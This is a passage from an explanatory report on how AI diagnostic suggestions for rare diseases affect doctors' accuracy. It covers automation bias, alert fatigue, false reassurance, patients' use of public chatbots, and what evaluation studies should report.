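Seeing a suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by about 17 percentage points, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The increase for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be much smaller or larger. If the pattern is real, these doctors were not good at telling right advice from wrong, and they benefited overall because the assistant was right more often than wrong.

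Other studies also found both benefit and harm. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI help raised the readers' AUROC from 0.69 to 0.90, but they followed the AI in 70% of its misses and about three quarters of its false positives.

### Ranked lists and reasoning

How a system presents its answer may affect how readily doctors accept its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each diagnosed 20 published cases. The ranges below depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

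| Form of advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists were 12 percentage points more accurate with the AI's step-by-step reasoning than when working alone. A ranked list of five diagnoses raised their accuracy by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the five options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others.

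That would matter for rare diseases, because most of the systems produce a ranked list. The evidence is fairly thin, though. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, and those cases differed between groups, so some of the wrong answers on the lists may just have been more believable. The Chengdu study also found no benefit from showing reasoning, although its physicians had already seen the list and might have settled on an answer.

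In a mammography experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, having radiologists commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice did little to protect them from wrong advice. Researchers secretly shifted some of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of cases when they saw it first, and the rate of wrongly revised answers was 34% when they saw it second.

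Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks on brain scans made inexperienced readers much more suspicious of normal vessels but did not change very experienced readers' ratings of them. Few doctors can gain that much experience with a disease that affects one person in a million.

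Some doctors make the opposite mistake and give the AI's output too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly for this reason. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence. In the running example, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 12. If the doctor's own impression has a ratio of 10, multiplying the two would raise a 1% probability of disease to 55%. But if the flag and the impression both rest on the same three symptoms in the record, the true figure could be close to the 11% that the flag alone implies.

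### Doctors who do not learn that the AI is wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice a bad system after using it for a while. The experiment used an invented rare disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", and an invented drug. Physicians saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, decided whether to give each the drug, and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

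In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share given it | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating, 0–100 | 70 | 51 | 50 for both |
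| Useless drug: share given it | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating, 0–100 | 68 | 47 | 0 for both |

The physicians kept treating the two groups differently and came to believe that the drug worked better in one of them. In the second experiment, they also believed that an ineffective drug had a substantial effect. In the first experiment, neither their attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

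The task was about treatment rather than diagnosis, and it was highly artificial. The physicians had no medical details to check the labels against, and nobody told them that the AI might be unreliable. No group received the same labels from a human colleague, so the experiments don't show that an AI's label is more persuasive than a colleague's. Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying the results to real decisions.

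In some ways, doctors have less chance to learn in real diagnosis than in the experiment, where they found out about every patient within seconds. A clinic that tests only flagged people will discover its false positives, but it may not hear about a missed patient for years, if ever. Vinas told Spichak that AI errors might be harder to detect in rare diseases because the evidence is poorer and the uncertainty greater. But wrong advice can only turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, and doctors diagnose rare diseases correctly less often to begin with.

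### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many false ones. A rare disease tool could cause it. If 76 of MendelScan's algorithms each flagged patients at the median rate, they would raise about 28 flags in a practice with 10,000 patients. If precision is 3%, there is a 43% chance that all 28 are false. A GP who saw only false flags could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the tool was worthless.

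Clinicians reject many flags. In the MendelScan pilot, they did so after consideration and often for good reasons, but nobody tested all the rejected patients, so it isn't known how many true cases were missed.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and received AI alerts for bleeding inside the skull. Only 18.5% agreed that false alerts were infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 34% thought the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits. Half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 did when it contradicted their first impression. That is worrying for case-finding, because a flag for a disease the doctor never suspected will nearly always contradict the doctor's impression. However, the survey measured opinions, and radiologists who say they distrust an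 alert may still recheck the scan.

Evidence that low precision makes clinicians dismiss *true* alerts is weaker. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with those who followed a human. The odds of a correct final decision after a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Together, these results look more like healthy scepticism with a modest downside than like fatigue. Researchers could test the effect of precision directly by showing clinicians the same true flags mixed with different numbers of false ones and counting how many true flags they reject each time.

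### Reassurance from a negative answer

An AI system can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag disease. In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median recall for cancers the tool had missed fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze also fixed on fewer points per second in those cases. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI had not highlighted the right area.

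On normal mammograms that the tool had marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so false prompts did not do similar damage. This may be partly because the tool displays a suspicion score beside each mark. In one normal case, where the scores were only 10% and 35%, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. The study was small, used one company's software and deliberately included many AI errors, so it doesn't show how often the tool would cause readers to miss a cancer in practice.

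Low recall makes false reassurance especially dangerous. Suppose doctors would eventually diagnose 50 of 100 patients with a rare disease without the tool. A tool with MendelScan's median recall of 3.8% would flag about four of the 100. Doctors would have diagnosed two of those four anyway, so the tool would add two diagnoses. If the absence of a flag led doctors to give up on 5% of the other 48 patients they would have diagnosed, they would miss more than two, and the tool would reduce the total number of patients diagnosed. With a recall of 78%, the same behaviour would lead doctors to miss less than one patient on average, while the tool would add 39 diagnoses.

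It is unknown whether this happens with rare disease tools. The risk is probably low when software searches records in the background, since a GP who receives reports only on flagged patients has no reason to think about the others. It should be higher when a doctor asks a system about one patient and the disease the doctor suspects isn't on the list it returns.

Doctors don't always accept an AI's result when it wrongly finds nothing. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* concerns osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones break easily. At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them. In 52 of those 76, the AI had missed a fracture. This count leaves out any fracture that both the AI and most of the radiologists missed, so it can't show how often they were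 wrong together.

### Patients who use public AI systems

Patients can now look for a diagnosis without a clinician. The Boston researchers used a publicly available model, and a patient with a copy of an old genetic test can try something similar at home. Finlayson and Rehm discuss this in a 2026 *NEJM AI* commentary, *When Genomic Reanalysis Leaves the Laboratory*. NSGC, the American society of genetic counsellors, says the commentary describes how consumer AI is reshaping the reanalysis of genetic tests for people with rare diseases.

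In Boston, specialists and a clinical laboratory filtered the leads before any family heard about them. A patient working alone gets unfiltered leads, and whichever doctor the patient shows them to has to check them. Excluding the sudden-death cases, the Boston yield was 9.1%. If 1,000 patients with unsolved tests each brought one lead to a clinic and the yield was the same, 91 leads would be right and 909 wrong. At half an hour per lead, the clinic would spend about five and a half hours per diagnosis, which many would consider worthwhile. But patients' own leads would probably be right less often, because the Boston team prepared its data carefully and refined its instructions on solved cases.

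Precision would be far lower among people with everyday symptoms, because few of them have a rare disease. The Chengdu study also shows how a worried person could collect many false leads by asking repeatedly. When its researchers gave GPT-4o the same hospital record five times, the lists of diseases had an average similarity of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that is an average over pairs of lists, two lists of ten diseases typically had fewer than three in common. Asking again therefore raises the chance of seeing the right disease, along with several frightening wrong ones.

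The Chengdu researchers advise against self-diagnosis. They argue that untrained people often can't report their history or physical signs objectively, want one definite answer, and may end up anxious and mistrustful of doctors. They also mention a family that used ChatGPT to identify a rare congenital disease that doctors had long misdiagnosed. Such stories are evidence that patients can succeed, but they can't be used to estimate precision, because families who spent months pursuing a wrong answer rarely make the news.

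### What a study should report

A clinician deciding whether to use a tool first needs to know the disease's prevalence in the test set and where the patients came from. With this information and the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, anyone can recalculate precision for their own clinic.

The number of flags per true case is easier to use in planning than a precision of a fraction of a percent. A study of a case-finding tool should report this number for the population the tool is meant to search, and separately for patients who did not already have the diagnosis.

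Studies should report recall by disease, or at least by group of diseases, along with the number of cases. PhenoBrain's average recall@3 was 61%, but it was 14 of 15 for children and 6 of 15 (40%) for heart patients. A cardiologist who knew only the average would expect too much. Without the number of cases, the cardiologist might not realise that the 40% is based on 15 people.

A study should test clinicians with and without the tool, and report results separately for cases where the tool was right and where it was wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a 2025 study of people interpreting X-rays, did this. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, a tool that is right 80% of the time would raise accuracy by about 10 points. liteOdyssey's first suggestion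 was right for 20% of patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, and a tool that is right that often would lower accuracy by about one point. The effects would surely differ for rare diseases, so these tools need their own trials, in which the AI errs as often as it does in practice and some patients have no rare disease.

Such trials should also measure the clinicians' time. Cusacovich and colleagues found that consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds (11%) longer. The Boston team plans to measure false positives, clinician effort, time and cost savings, and whether using the model changes patients' care.
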